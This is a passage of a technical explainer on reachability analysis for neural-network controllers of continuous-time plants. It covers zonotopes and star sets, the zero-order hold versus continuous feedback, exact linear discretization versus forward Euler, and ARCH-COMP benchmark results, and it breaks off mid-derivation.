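# Coupling neural network controller outputs with reachability analysis of continuous-time plants

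## What is being computed when a neural network controls a continuous-time system?

A neural network control system is a feedback loop in which a neural network steers a physical system, called the plant. The plant may be a car, an aircraft or a pendulum, and it moves continuously according to a differential equation. The network runs on a digital computer and acts only at fixed instants. At each instant, it receives a measurement of the plant and computes a control value, such as a torque or an acceleration. The plant then runs under that value until the next instant.

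Reachability analysis is one way to prove that such a loop is safe. A reachability tool takes the set of all allowed starting states and computes a set that contains every state the loop can reach from them over a given period. If that set contains no unsafe states, then no trajectory enters an unsafe state during that period. Simulation alone can't prove this, because each run follows one trajectory from one starting state, and there are infinitely many starting states.

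For example, in *NNV*, Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) analysed a car that follows another using a learned cruise controller. A network with five layers of 20 neurons sets the follower's acceleration every 0.1 seconds. The leading car brakes suddenly, and for the next five seconds the gap must be at least 10 metres plus 1.4 times the follower's speed. The starting states form a box in which the leader is between positions 90 and 92, moving at 20 to 30 metres per second, and the follower is between 30 and 31, moving at 30 to 30.5 metres per second. Every state in this box is safe, with at least 6 metres to spare. The analysis must determine whether the gap stays safe over the 50 control decisions that follow.

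### The loop

The plant's state $x$ is a list of numbers that, together with the control $u$, determines how the plant moves next through $x' = f(x, u)$. The network often receives only an output $y = Cx$, where the matrix $C$ selects or combines entries of the state. In the cruise control example in the NNV tool documentation, *Neural Network Control Systems*, the state has six entries (position, speed and acceleration for each of two cars), and the outputs are the gap, the relative speed and the follower's own speed.

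The controller $F$ is a feedforward network with ReLU neurons. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector and replaces every negative entry by zero; the last layer often skips the replacement. If $h$ is the control period, the fixed time between two updates, then the loop obeys

$$x'(t) = f(x(t), u_k), \qquad u_k = F(C\,x(kh)), \qquad kh \le t \le (k+1)h.$$

Zhang, Ruan and Xu (2023), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, set up the loop in essentially this way. They require $f$ to be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its value changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its arguments. This guarantees exactly one trajectory from each starting state. The control stays constant within each sampling period (a zero-order hold), so a tool can analyse the network at the sampling instants and the plant in between.

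### Reachable sets and what they can prove

Let $X_0$ be the set of starting states. The reachable set at time $t$ is the set of all states the loop can be in at time $t$ if it starts in $X_0$. If there are disturbances, such as wind, the reachable set includes every state the loop can be in under any disturbance the model allows.

Reachability tools compute two kinds of enclosure. A time-point set encloses the states reachable at a single instant, while a time-interval set encloses all states reachable at any instant in an interval. The time-point set at each sampling instant is used to bound the network's input, because the plant is measured at those instants. A safety proof requires the time-interval sets, because the plant can enter a forbidden region after one sampling instant and leave before the next.

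Computing these sets exactly is usually impossible. Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021), in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, note that for many types of system, including some with very simple dynamics, no algorithm can decide in finitely many steps whether the system can reach a given state. One relevant exception is a linear plant that moves in discrete time steps under a ReLU network. Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*, gave an algorithm that returns the exact reachable sets for this case. For a general nonlinear plant in continuous time, a tool has to compute an over-approximation, a set that contains the true reachable set and may be larger.

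An over-approximation is enough to prove safety, because if it contains no unsafe states, neither does the true set inside it. But an over-approximation that does contain unsafe states doesn't prove that the system is unsafe. Suppose the gap must be at least 50 metres, the true gaps at some instant range from 52 to 60, and the tool returns the enclosure 48 to 62. The enclosure includes gaps below 50 even though the loop is safe, and the enclosure alone is not enough to tell this case from a real violation.

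This is why tools have three verdicts. A method that computes exact sets can return "safe" or "unsafe", but an over-approximating method can by itself return only "safe" or "unknown". NNV therefore also runs simulations to look for a counterexample (1,000 random ones in the cruise study). If any trajectory enters the unsafe region, the verdict is "unsafe". If none does, it remains "unknown". *Manual* (Althoff, Kochdumper and colleagues), the handbook of the toolbox CORA, describes inner-approximations, which are sets that lie wholly inside the true reachable set. If one of these touches the unsafe states, the violation is real. CORA computes them only at time points, not over intervals.

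So a loose enclosure never produces a false proof, but it can prevent proofs that a tighter one would allow. Most of the technical work on these loops goes into keeping the enclosure tight.

### Zonotopes and star sets

A computer needs a finite description of each set. Two descriptions do most of the work when a ReLU network controls a differential equation.

A zonotope consists of a centre $c$ and a list of vectors $g_1, \dots, g_p$, the generators. It contains every point

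$$c + \beta_1 g_1 + \dots + \beta_p g_p, \qquad -1 \le \beta_i \le 1.$$

The centre $(1,1)$ and the generators $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$ and $(1,0)$ define a hexagon. Its interval hull, the smallest axis-aligned box around it, runs from $-2$ to $4$ horizontally and from $-1$ to $3$ vertically. The hexagon has area 16 and the box has area 24, so replacing the hexagon with its interval hull increases the area by 50%.

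A star set also has a centre $c$ and a list of vectors $v_1, \dots, v_m$, here called basis vectors. The difference is in what the coefficients may do. A star contains every point $c + \alpha_1 v_1 + \dots + \alpha_m v_m$ whose coefficients satisfy a predicate, which in this setting is a list of linear inequalities. Take the centre $(0,0)$, the basis vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the predicate

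$$\alpha_1 \ge -1, \qquad \alpha_1 + 2\alpha_2 \le 1, \qquad \alpha_1 - 2\alpha_2 \le 1.$$

This star is a triangle with corners $(1,0)$, $(-1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. No zonotope equals it, because every zonotope is symmetric about its centre and a triangle is not. Every zonotope, however, is a star whose predicate keeps each coefficient between $-1$ and $1$. A tool can therefore reuse a zonotope as a star without loss, but it must generally enlarge a star to turn it into a zonotope.

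Analyzing the loop requires three operations on these sets and a way to compute their bounds. A linear map multiplies every point by a matrix. The Minkowski sum of two sets contains every sum of one element from each. It treats the two elements as independent, even when they are not. For example, if $x$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, then $x - x$ is always zero, but the Minkowski sum of the interval $[-1, 1]$ and its negative is $[-2, 2]$. Half-space intersection keeps the part of a set on one side of a flat boundary.

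| Operation | Zonotope | Star set with linear predicate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map | Exact and cheap: multiply centre and generators | Exact and cheap: multiply centre and basis vectors, keep the predicate |
| Minkowski sum | Exact and cheap: add the centres, join the generator lists | Exact and cheap: add the centres, join the basis vectors and the predicates |
| Half-space intersection | Usually not a zonotope, so the tool must enclose it | Exact and cheap: add one inequality to the predicate |
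| Bounds on one coordinate | A sum of absolute values | Two linear programs |

General polytopes, the obvious alternative, do badly on this list. In the comparison by Althoff and colleagues, the computation needed for a Minkowski sum grows exponentially with the dimension for polytopes, whether they are described by their faces or their corners, but only linearly for zonotopes.

Plant analysis consists largely of linear maps and Minkowski sums. At each short time step, the tool multiplies the current set by a matrix, then adds one set for the inputs and another for the approximation error. Stars could do this too, but the analysis must bound the states repeatedly, and zonotopes allow it to do so with a formula instead of an optimization problem (last row of the table). Each sum makes the generator list longer, so tools regularly replace a zonotope with a slightly larger one that has fewer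 generators.

A ReLU neuron treats positive and negative inputs differently, so computing its exact effect on a set can require cutting the set, the operation that zonotopes lack. If ReLU is applied to the first coordinate of the triangle above, the part with $x_1 \ge 0$ is unchanged. It is a smaller triangle, again a star, with corners $(1,0)$, $(0,\tfrac12)$ and $(0,-\tfrac12)$. The part with $x_1 < 0$ collapses onto the vertical axis and becomes the segment from $(0,-1)$ to $(0,1)$, also a star. The segment extends above and below the small triangle, so the union is not convex and no single star with a linear predicate can describe it. A neuron whose input has the same sign over the whole set causes no cut. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022) points out that, in the worst case, a network with $v$ neurons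 turns one input set into $2^v$ convex pieces. The approximate star method avoids this growth by enclosing the effect of each neuron in a single, slightly larger star.

The choice of set affects both how many networks can be proved safe and how long the analysis takes. Tran and colleagues tested methods on 45 networks that give turn advice to aircraft at risk of collision. For one safety property, the zonotope method proved 2 networks safe in 3 seconds altogether. The approximate star method proved 29 safe in 52 seconds. The exact star method determined whether each of the 45 was safe, and took 1,371 seconds. These networks had no plant attached. In a closed loop, the exact method takes more computation because each piece of the network's output set becomes a separate plant set, which can split again at the next sampling instant.

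In their 2019 paper on an emergency braking system, Tran and colleagues dealt with this by merging the pieces into their interval hull after every step. They chose the interval hull over the convex hull because it takes less computation. Merging can lose a lot of accuracy. For the small triangle and the segment above, the interval hull is a box of area 2 around shapes whose total area is one half. On the braking system, though, the results were almost the same with and without merging, and 50 steps took 104 seconds with it and 831 seconds without.

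### The algorithm

Most of what follows uses two MATLAB tools. CORA, the Continuous Reachability Analyzer from the Technical University of Munich, computes reachable sets for linear and nonlinear plants and for plants that switch between modes. It offers many set representations, including zonotopes, and can also analyse a loop with a neural network controller without help from another tool.

NNV (Neural Network Verification), a tool from Vanderbilt University, computes the output sets of networks and represents them mainly as stars. When the plant is nonlinear or has several modes, NNV calls CORA to analyze the plant and uses its own methods for the network.

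The computation has the same basic structure in both tools. Its inputs are the starting set $X_0$, the network, the plant, the period $h$, the number of periods $K$ and a set of unsafe states.

1. Set $R_0 = X_0$ and $k = 0$.
2. **Network step.** Compute the output set $C R_k$, and from it a set $U_k$ that contains every control the network can issue.
3. **Control hand-over.** Pass $U_k$ to the plant analysis, as the range of a control that stays constant for one period.
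4. **Plant step.** Starting from $R_k$, enclose everything the plant can do between $kh$ and $(k+1)h$. This yields time-interval sets for the whole period and a time-point set $R_{k+1}$ for its end. The tool usually divides the period into shorter integration steps of length $r$.
5. **Safety check.** If a time-interval set meets the unsafe states, stop with "unknown" and search for a counterexample by simulation.
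6. **State hand-over.** Pass $R_{k+1}$ back to the network analysis and increase $k$ by one. If $k = K$, stop with "safe"; otherwise return to step 2.

In the cruise example, $K$ is 50. Some tools run the whole loop before checking safety, which changes the running time but not what a "safe" verdict means. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) still alternates between the same two steps, but with different methods. It uses CROWN, which bounds a network by linear functions, for the controller, and Taylor models, which are polynomials with an error interval attached, for the plant.

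The weakness of the scheme is that its errors compound. Any overestimate in $R_{k+1}$ enlarges the input to the network, which enlarges the next control set, which enlarges the next plant set. Zhang and colleagues observe that a network tool and a plant tool can each be tight when run alone but give a loose result after a few control steps when connected. Their method instead treats the entire loop as one function of the starting state and searches for its largest and smallest values. For tools that keep the two analyses separate, the result depends heavily on what information passes between them. If the plant analysis receives only the set $U_k$, without a record of which control belongs to which state, it has to allow every state in $R_k$ to occur with every control in $U_k$, including pairs that the network would never produce.

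## What does holding the control constant change?

Under a zero-order hold, the control stays constant for one period of length $h$, then jumps to its next value. At each jump, the plant's dynamics change but its state does not (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2019, *ReachNN*). For example, a car whose commanded acceleration switches from 1 to −2 m/s² has the same position and speed just before and just after the switch.

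The hold makes the loop easier to analyse, because it takes the network out of the differential equation for the length of a period.

### The extended system

During period $k$ the plant obeys $x' = f(x, u_k)$. For a single starting state, $u_k$ is a known value. For a set of starting states, it could be any value that the network gives on that set, so the plant analysis needs a way to represent a control that is unknown but doesn't change. Kochdumper and colleagues add the control to the state and give it a derivative of zero:

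$$\begin{pmatrix} x' \\ u' \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} f(x, u) \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The starting set of this extended system consists of pairs of a state and a control. Without disturbances, each pair $(x_0, u_0)$ has exactly one trajectory. Because $u' = 0$, the control stays at $u_0$, so $x$ follows $x' = f(x, u_0)$, the plant's dynamics under the hold. If the starting set contains the pair $(x, F(Cx))$ for every $x$ in $R_k$, then any enclosure of the extended system's reachable set also encloses every trajectory the real loop can follow in that period. At the end of the period, the tool drops the control coordinates, which leaves $R_{k+1}$ for the next network step.

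The network appears only in the starting set, not in the differential equation, so the tool can analyze the network once per period and use any reachability method for nonlinear plants in between. Each control adds one dimension to the plant, so the cruise control plant grows from six dimensions to seven. Disturbances such as wind can still vary during the period, because only the control has a derivative of zero.

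Keeping the network out of the differential equation also avoids a problem with differentiability. Many plant methods rely on derivatives of $f$, which is usually smooth, but a ReLU network has kinks where neurons switch on or off. Huang and colleagues point out that Taylor models need differentiable functions and so can't directly approximate such a network.

The soundness proof also treats the network step and the plant step separately. Huang and colleagues show that the computed sets contain every reachable state if, in every period, the network step encloses every control the network can output and the plant step encloses every solution of the differential equation for those controls. A developer can therefore replace either step without re-proving the other.

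### Three models of the control within a period

A plant analysis that receives a control set $U_k$ can interpret it in more than one way, and some tools don't use a hold at all. Three models are common:

- Constant control: $u(t) = u$ for the whole period, where $u$ is some unknown element of $U_k$.
- Varying control: $u(t)$ can change at any moment and in any way, as long as it stays in $U_k$.
- Continuous feedback: $u(t) = F(Cx(t))$ at every moment, as if the network ran infinitely fast.

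The extended system holds the control constant. Allowing the control to vary gives a reachable set that contains the one for constant control, because constant signals are among those allowed. A safety proof under varying control therefore also holds for the sampled loop, but varying control gives a looser enclosure.

Continuous feedback is a different system from the sampled loop, and neither system's reachable set contains the other's. A one-dimensional example shows this. The plant is $x' = u$, and the network computes $F(x) = -ax$, which two ReLU neurons can do exactly. The state starts at $x = 1$, and the sampling period is one second.

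With $a = 1$, the sampled loop applies the control −1 for the whole first second, and $x$ reaches 0. Under continuous feedback, the control weakens as $x$ shrinks, so $x(t) = e^{-t}$ and $x$ is 0.37 after one second. The sampled loop therefore meets a requirement that $x$ be at most 0.1 after one second, but continuous feedback does not.

With $a = 3$ the result is reversed. Continuous feedback gives $x = e^{-3t}$, which decays quickly. The sampled loop holds the control at −3 for the first second, so $x$ overshoots zero and reaches −2, then 4 and −8 at the next two samples. A requirement that $x$ stay between −1.5 and 1.5 therefore holds only for continuous feedback.

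Varying control allows any signal with values in the control set, so it covers continuous feedback only if that set is large enough. In the example with $a = 1$, the network's output at the sampling instant is −1, so $U_0 = \{-1\}$. Continuous feedback uses controls from −1 up to −0.37 during the first second, and all but the first lie outside $U_0$. To cover continuous feedback, the tool would need the network's outputs on every state the plant visits during the period, not only the states at the sampling instant.

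### How much varying control adds: the double integrator

The gap between constant and varying control has an exact size for the double integrator $x'' = u$, a cart whose acceleration is the control. Suppose the cart starts at rest at position 0 and $u$ lies between −1 and 1. Under constant control, its velocity after one period is $uh$ and its position is $uh^2/2$. The reachable set is the segment

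$$\left( \tfrac{1}{2}u h^2,\; u h \right), \qquad -1 \le u \le 1.$$

This set has no area because the velocity $v$ determines the position through $x = vh/2$. For example, a cart with zero velocity at the end of the period never left position 0.

Under varying control, the cart can accelerate at 1 for half the period and brake at −1 for the other half. It ends at rest, but at position $h^2/4$, and no constant control takes it there. Haddad and Halder (2021), in *The Curious Case of Integrator Reach Sets, Part I*, derived the exact boundary of such sets for chains of integrators of any length. For the cart the boundary consists of two parabolas, and its points come from controls that switch once between −1 and 1. If the control is −1 at first and 1 for the last $s$ seconds, the cart ends at position $s^2 - h^2/2$ with velocity $2s - h$. Eliminating $s$, and doing the same for the opposite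 order, gives the region

$$\frac{(h+v)^2}{4} - \frac{h^2}{2} \;\le\; x \;\le\; \frac{h^2}{2} - \frac{(h-v)^2}{4}, \qquad -h \le v \le h.$$

At velocity $v$ this region is $(h^2 - v^2)/2$ wide. Integrating over $v$ gives an area of $2h^3/3$, which agrees with Haddad and Halder's general volume formula.

Both sets have the same interval hull, which runs from $-h^2/2$ to $h^2/2$ in position and from $-h$ to $h$ in velocity. Assuming constant control therefore does not tighten the bound at the end of the period if a tool stores only this box. To get a tighter bound, the tool needs a representation that can store a slanted segment, such as a zonotope or a star.

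The gap is small in absolute terms when the period is short. If the controls in $U_k$ lie within $\mu$ of their midpoint, letting the control vary during a period of length $h$ extends the reachable positions by at most $\mu h^2/4$ on either side of the segment. With $\mu = 1$ m/s², this is 2.5 millimetres for a period of 0.1 seconds and 25 centimetres for a period of one second.

The gap also shrinks in relative terms over several periods. Suppose the cart runs for a total time $T$ divided into $K$ periods, with a freely chosen constant control in each. Its reachable set is then a zonotope with $K$ generators and an area of

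$$\frac{2T^3}{3}\left(1 - \frac{1}{K^2}\right).$$

Two periods give 75% of the area for varying control, and ten give 99%. This fits Haddad and Halder's description of the set for varying control as a limit of zonotopes with more and more generators. But the calculation lets the controls vary independently between periods. In a closed loop, even a small gap can compound from one period to the next.

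Varying control has another drawback when the possible controls don't form a convex set. Haddad and Halder note that replacing a control set by its convex hull doesn't change the reachable set under varying control for these linear plants. A cart restricted to the two values −1 and 1 has the same reachable set as a cart that can use any value in between, because it can switch rapidly between the two. Under constant control, the restricted cart can reach only the two endpoints of the segment. This matters for controllers that choose from a short list of commands, such as "climb" and "descend", because varying control also allows every mixture of those commands.

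### Continuous feedback and faster controllers

Continuous feedback is an idealization of a very fast controller. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, studied it because existing methods got worse as the control frequency rose. Their example is an aircraft taxiing along a runway at 5 metres per second. A network estimates the aircraft's sideways offset and heading from a camera image, and a fixed formula turns the estimates into a steering angle. For the analysis, a second network generates the images from the aircraft's state.

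They divided the state space into 16,384 cells and computed the share of cells from which the aircraft provably stays on the runway.

| Control model | Cells verified |
|---|---|
| Hold, 1 Hz | 90% |
| Hold, 2 Hz | 89% |
| Hold, 10 Hz | 76% |
| Hold, 100 Hz | 0% |
| Continuous feedback | 84% |

ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues attribute the decline at 100 Hz to errors that accumulate at every step. Their method replaces each reachable set with the whole cells it touches, and with a 100 Hz controller it does this a hundred times per second. The decline is not evidence that the aircraft is less safe at 100 Hz, because a cell without a proof is only undetermined, and faster updates normally improve control.

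There is also a reason that doesn't depend on cells. Zhang and colleagues bound how far apart two trajectories can drift within one period. Let $L_x$ and $L_u$ limit how strongly $f$ reacts to changes in the state and in the control, and let $L_n$ limit how strongly the network's output reacts to changes in the state. If two trajectories start the period a distance $d$ apart, then after a time $t$ within it they are at most

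$$(1 + L_u L_n t)\, e^{L_x t}\, d$$

apart. The network's sensitivity $L_n$ stands outside the exponential because the network acts only once. Over a total time $T$ with $K$ periods, the control contributes a factor of $(1 + L_u L_n T/K)^K$, which grows with $K$. For $L_u L_n = 10$ and $T = 1$, the factor is 11 with one period, 1,024 with ten and about 13,800 with a hundred. Its limit is $e^{10}$, about 22,000, which is also the factor that the same argument gives for continuous feedback. The real trajectories may well converge, because a good controller pushes them together. But the bound ignores this, and so does a plant analysis that combines every state with every control.

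To analyse continuous feedback, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues replaced the network in each cell with a linear function plus an error range, which CORA can handle as part of the plant. The replacement has to be valid wherever the aircraft goes during a time step, which may be outside the cell. Choosing the region for the linear function therefore requires the reachable set, which can't be computed without the linear function. To get around this, they simulated random trajectories, drew a region around their start and end points, enlarged it by a margin and ran the reachability analysis. If the computed sets left the region, they increased the margin and tried again.

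However, the 84% is not proven, because it relies on error ranges estimated by comparing the network with the linear function. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues tried to confirm these ranges with two network verifiers, but for about 80% of the cells, the verifiers timed out or failed with an error. Most of the remaining cells passed, but a few had counterexamples that exceeded the range by around 5%. Widening all ranges by 10% reduced the verified share from 84% to 83%, and the verification attempts gave similar results. Even a complete proof for continuous feedback wouldn't cover a 100 Hz controller with a hold without a further argument that bounds the difference between the two loops.

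### When the two models give opposite verdicts

This difference decides the result in one case from ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition in which developers run their verification tools on shared benchmarks. The benchmarks in the neural network controller category specify sampled controllers. The tool immrax, from the Georgia Institute of Technology, supports only continuous feedback, so its developers analyse each benchmark without holding the control constant between samples.

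One benchmark is a pendulum hinged at its lower end, with a network that sets the torque $\tau$ every 0.05 seconds. The pendulum's angle from upright, $\theta$, obeys $\theta'' = 2\sin\theta + 8\tau$. It starts between 1 and 1.175 radians, with an angular velocity between 0 and 0.2 radians per second. The angle must stay between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 seconds until 1 second, so the controller has ten periods to bring it below 1 radian.

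Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) report in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* that CORA, NNV, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved this requirement for the sampled loop. The last two enclose the plant with Taylor models. immrax reported a violation. A simulation from the upper corner of the starting set, where the angle and the velocity are largest, failed to get below 1 radian in time. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) report the same results for the pendulum in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, except that NNV didn't take part that year.

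Both verdicts are probably correct, each for its own system. A loose enclosure can't explain the disagreement, because it would lead to "unknown" rather than to a trajectory that breaks the requirement. An error in one of the other tools is also unlikely, since they use different methods and agree. Neither report explains why the hold helps here, but it may be the same effect as in the example with $a = 1$. The held control would keep pushing at the strength that suited an earlier state, so the pendulum would arrive sooner.

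A short period evidently doesn't make the two models interchangeable, since the pendulum's period of 0.05 seconds is among the shortest in the competition. Yet immrax and the sample-and-hold tools all reported success on a benchmark with a period of 0.5 seconds, in which a rotating weight stabilizes a cart. Whether the results agree depends on how much room the requirement leaves compared with the difference between the two loops. When immrax verifies a benchmark, its proof applies to the continuous-feedback loop, not to the sampled controller in the benchmark's definition.

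The second reported disagreement is less clear. In the attitude control benchmark, a network adjusts the torques on a rotating rigid body every 0.1 seconds, and the body must avoid an unsafe set for three seconds. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verify this. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues write in their discussion that immrax found a counterexample, and their results table marks the benchmark as falsified, but their description of the immrax run says it was verified. Sasaki and colleagues also list the result as falsified in their table and verified in their description. The benchmark's definition may be part of the cause, because it requires the body to avoid the unsafe set but then sets tools the task of showing that this requirement does not hold. Until someone resolves the contradiction, only the pendulum is good evidence that the choice of model can reverse a verdict.

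### Delay and irregular timing

The zero-order hold is itself an idealization. In the loop equations, $u_k$ takes effect the instant the network receives the state, which leaves no time for computation. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) uses a less strict model in which the controller runs once per period and only has to finish before the period ends. The period is one second in its example, an aircraft collision-avoidance controller.

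The ARCH-COMP benchmarks mostly give a control period and no delay. CartPole, a benchmark in which a cart balances a pole, instead lists a controller "latency" of 0.02 seconds. This is probably a control period too, because Sasaki and colleagues later cite CartPole as a case where frequent control steps make the analysis difficult.

ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues observe that most systems run at a nominally fixed control frequency that fluctuates slightly, so neither a fixed period nor continuous feedback describes them exactly. They leave the analysis of variable control frequencies to future work.

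## How is a linear plant advanced from one sampling instant to the next?

A plant is linear if its differential equation has the form $x' = Ax + Bu$ with fixed matrices $A$ and $B$. Under a zero-order hold, this equation has a closed-form solution, so a tool can compute the state at the next sampling instant without approximating the dynamics. Enclosing the states between two sampling instants takes more work, and not every tool does it.

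### The exact update

The solution uses the matrix exponential,

$$e^{At} = I + At + \frac{(At)^2}{2!} + \frac{(At)^3}{3!} + \dots$$

Its derivative is $Ae^{At}$ and its inverse is $e^{-At}$, as for ordinary numbers. Move the term $Ax$ to the left side of the plant's equation and multiply both sides by $e^{-At}$. The left side is then the derivative of a product:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(e^{-At}x(t)\right) = e^{-At}Bu.$$

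Because $u$ is constant, it can stay outside the integral. Integrating from $0$ to $h$ and multiplying by $e^{Ah}$ gives

$$x(h) = A_d\,x(0) + B_d\,u, \qquad A_d = e^{Ah}, \qquad B_d = \int_0^h e^{As}B\,ds.$$

The two matrices are the same in every period, so a tool computes them once. After that, each update is only a matrix multiplication.

Textbooks often write the integral as $A^{-1}(e^{Ah} - I)B$, which works only if $A$ has an inverse. For vehicles it usually doesn't. A car's position has no effect on how the car moves, so $A$ contains a column of zeros. Bak and Duggirala (2017), in *Simulation-Equivalent Reachability of Large Linear Systems with Inputs*, avoid the inverse by integrating the series term by term:

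$$B_d = \left(hI + \frac{Ah^2}{2!} + \frac{A^2h^3}{3!} + \dots\right)B.$$

A single exponential of a larger matrix gives both $A_d$ and $B_d$. The larger matrix belongs to the extended system, in which the control is a state with derivative zero:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} A & B \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad e^{Mh} = \begin{pmatrix} A_d & B_d \\ 0 & I \end{pmatrix}.$$

To see why, multiply $M$ by itself. The power $M^i$ has $A^i$ in its upper left block and $A^{i-1}B$ in its upper right block, so the upper right blocks add up to the series for $B_d$. For the cart with $x'' = u$, $M^3$ is zero and the series stops after three terms:

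$$e^{Mh} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & h & h^2/2 \\ 0 & 1 & h \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first row gives the new position, $x + hv + h^2u/2$, and the second gives the new speed, $v + hu$.

The cars in the cruise control example have a third state, because their acceleration $a$ follows the command $u$ with a lag: $a' = -2a + 2u$. Tran and colleagues discretized this plant with a zero-order hold and a period of 0.1 seconds. They first dropped the air drag term, $0.0001v^2$, because a linear plant can't contain a squared speed. At 30 metres per second, drag lowers the car's steady-state acceleration by 0.045 m/s². The update is therefore exact for a car without drag, and the linear and nonlinear versions did not always get the same verification result.

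In practice, "exact" also has numerical limits, since a computer must cut the series off somewhere. Althoff, Stursberg and Buss, in *Reachability Analysis of Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters and Inputs*, bound what this leaves out. If the tool keeps all terms up to order $p$, the error in each entry of $e^{At}$ is at most

$$\frac{(\|A\|t)^{p+1}}{(p+1)!}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}, \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{\|A\|t}{p+2} < 1,$$

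where $\|A\|$ is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of $A$. For the car, $\|A\| = 2$, and with $p = 4$ the error after 0.1 seconds is at most 0.000003. Rounding errors come on top of this. Althoff, Krogh and Stursberg, in *Analyzing Reachability of Linear Dynamic Systems with Parametric Uncertainties*, neglect them in their implementation and point out that interval arithmetic would cover them.

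The update also works for sets of states. The next time-point set contains $A_dx + B_du$ for every pair of state and control that can occur, and both zonotopes and stars can represent the result of this linear map exactly. A linear plant step therefore adds no error at the sampling instants, provided that the tool tracks which control belongs to which state.

### Forward Euler is a different plant

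A simpler way to get a discrete-time model is forward Euler integration, which assumes that the state keeps its initial rate of change for the whole step. Sasaki and colleagues define the discrete-time versions of the ARCH-COMP benchmarks this way, as $x(k+1) = x(k) + f(x(k))\,\Delta t$. For a linear plant, this amounts to replacing $A_d$ with $I + A\,\Delta t$ and $B_d$ with $B\,\Delta t$. For the car without drag and a step of 0.1 seconds, the two models are:

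| New value of | Exact update | Forward Euler |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | $0.8187a + 0.1813u$ | $0.8a + 0.2u$ |
| Speed | $v + 0.0906a + 0.0094u$ | $v + 0.1a$ |
| Position | $x + 0.1v + 0.0047a + 0.0003u$ | $x + 0.1v$ |

In the Euler model, a new command changes the acceleration after one step, the speed after two and the position after three. In the exact model, all three have changed by the end of the first step.

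These small differences add up. In the 2026 version of the cruise benchmark, the leading car brakes with a command of −2 m/s² for five seconds. Starting from zero acceleration and without drag, it ends up 20.5 metres short of where it would have been at constant speed. The Euler model gives 20.0 metres, so if the follower keeps its speed, the model overstates the gap by half a metre. A proof that the gap stays at least 30 centimetres above the limit would be correct for the Euler model, but the real gap could be 20 centimetres below the limit. The error is proportional to the step size, so ten Euler steps per control period would reduce it to 5 centimetres.

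Euler's error can also make a safe plant look unsafe. In the TORA benchmark, a rotating weight stabilizes a cart attached to a spring. Without the small push from the weight, the cart would obey $x'' = -x$ and oscillate with constant amplitude. Each Euler step of length $\Delta t$ multiplies that amplitude by $\sqrt{1 + \Delta t^2}$. One of the TORA controllers has a control period of one second, and its requirement runs for 20 seconds. With one Euler step per period, the amplitude of the free oscillation would grow by a factor of 1,024 over those 20 seconds.

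Proving the Euler model safe therefore proves the continuous plant safe only if the analysis includes a bound on the difference between them. For the car's acceleration, the difference in one step is exactly $0.0187(a - u)$. If $a$ and $u$ never differ by more than 2 m/s², then adding the interval from −0.0375 to 0.0375 after every Euler step gives a set that contains the true acceleration at each sampling instant. Speed and position need similar intervals. This method is sound, but a linear plant doesn't need it, because the exact update has the same form and takes no more computation once the exponential is known. There is more reason to use Euler for nonlinear plants, which rarely have a closed-form solution.

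### Safe at the samples, unsafe in between

Even an exact update gives the state only at the sampling instants. Suppose a cart starts at position 0 with speed 1 and has a constant acceleration of −2, so its position is $x(t) = t - t^2$. With a control period of one second, the cart is at 0 at both samples but reaches 0.25 halfway between them. If it must stay below 0.2, it meets the requirement at both samples but violates it for about 0.45 seconds in between.

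If the second derivative of a quantity never exceeds $c$ in absolute value, then over a sampling period $h$ the quantity stays within $ch^2/8$ of the straight line between its two sampled values. In the cart example, $c = 2$ and $h = 1$, which gives exactly 0.25. If the accelerations of two cars differ by at most 10 m/s², the gap between them can fall below the straight line by up to 1.25 centimetres when the period is 0.1 seconds, and by up to 1.25 metres when it is one second. The problem therefore mostly affects controllers with long sampling periods.

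Some linear models don't describe the plant's state between sampling instants. Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, in *Case Study*, verified a neural network that steers an underwater vehicle around an obstacle. They recorded manoeuvres in a simulator and fitted a linear model that advances the vehicle by one second per step, instead of starting from a differential equation. The algorithm checks at each step that the vehicle is more than 2 metres from the centre of the obstacle. At the average speed of 1.5 metres per second, a vehicle moving in a straight line could start and end a step just outside this circle but cut about 15 centimetres into it in between.

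In that study, the time between steps is probably not the largest source of error. The fitted model's positions differed from the simulator's by about 0.6 metres on average, four times the possible cut between steps. In one of the four scenarios, the vehicle stayed at least 12 metres from the obstacle's centre, so neither error could matter much. But for a vehicle that passes close by, a "safe" verdict applies only to the fitted model at whole seconds.

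### Enclosing a whole interval

Althoff, Krogh and Stursberg construct a time-interval set for each integration step of length $r$. Their method also allows for uncertainty in the matrix $A$, but the idea is easiest to follow for a known $A$ and a plant without control, $x' = Ax$, that starts in the set $R(0)$:

1. Compute the time-point set at the end of the step, $e^{Ar}R(0)$.
2. Form the convex hull of $R(0)$ and $e^{Ar}R(0)$. It contains the straight line from every starting state to the state it leads to.
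3. Enlarge the hull to allow for trajectories that curve away from these lines.

The convex hull of two zonotopes is usually not a zonotope, so a tool that works with zonotopes has to enclose the hull in a slightly larger zonotope. JuliaReach's *Discretization* lists methods with the same purpose under the name "conservative time discretization".

The size of the enlargement follows from the series for $e^{At}$. At time $t$, the point on the straight line is $x_0 + \tfrac{t}{r}(e^{Ar} - I)x_0$. Subtract this from the true state $e^{At}x_0$. The constant and linear terms cancel, and what remains is

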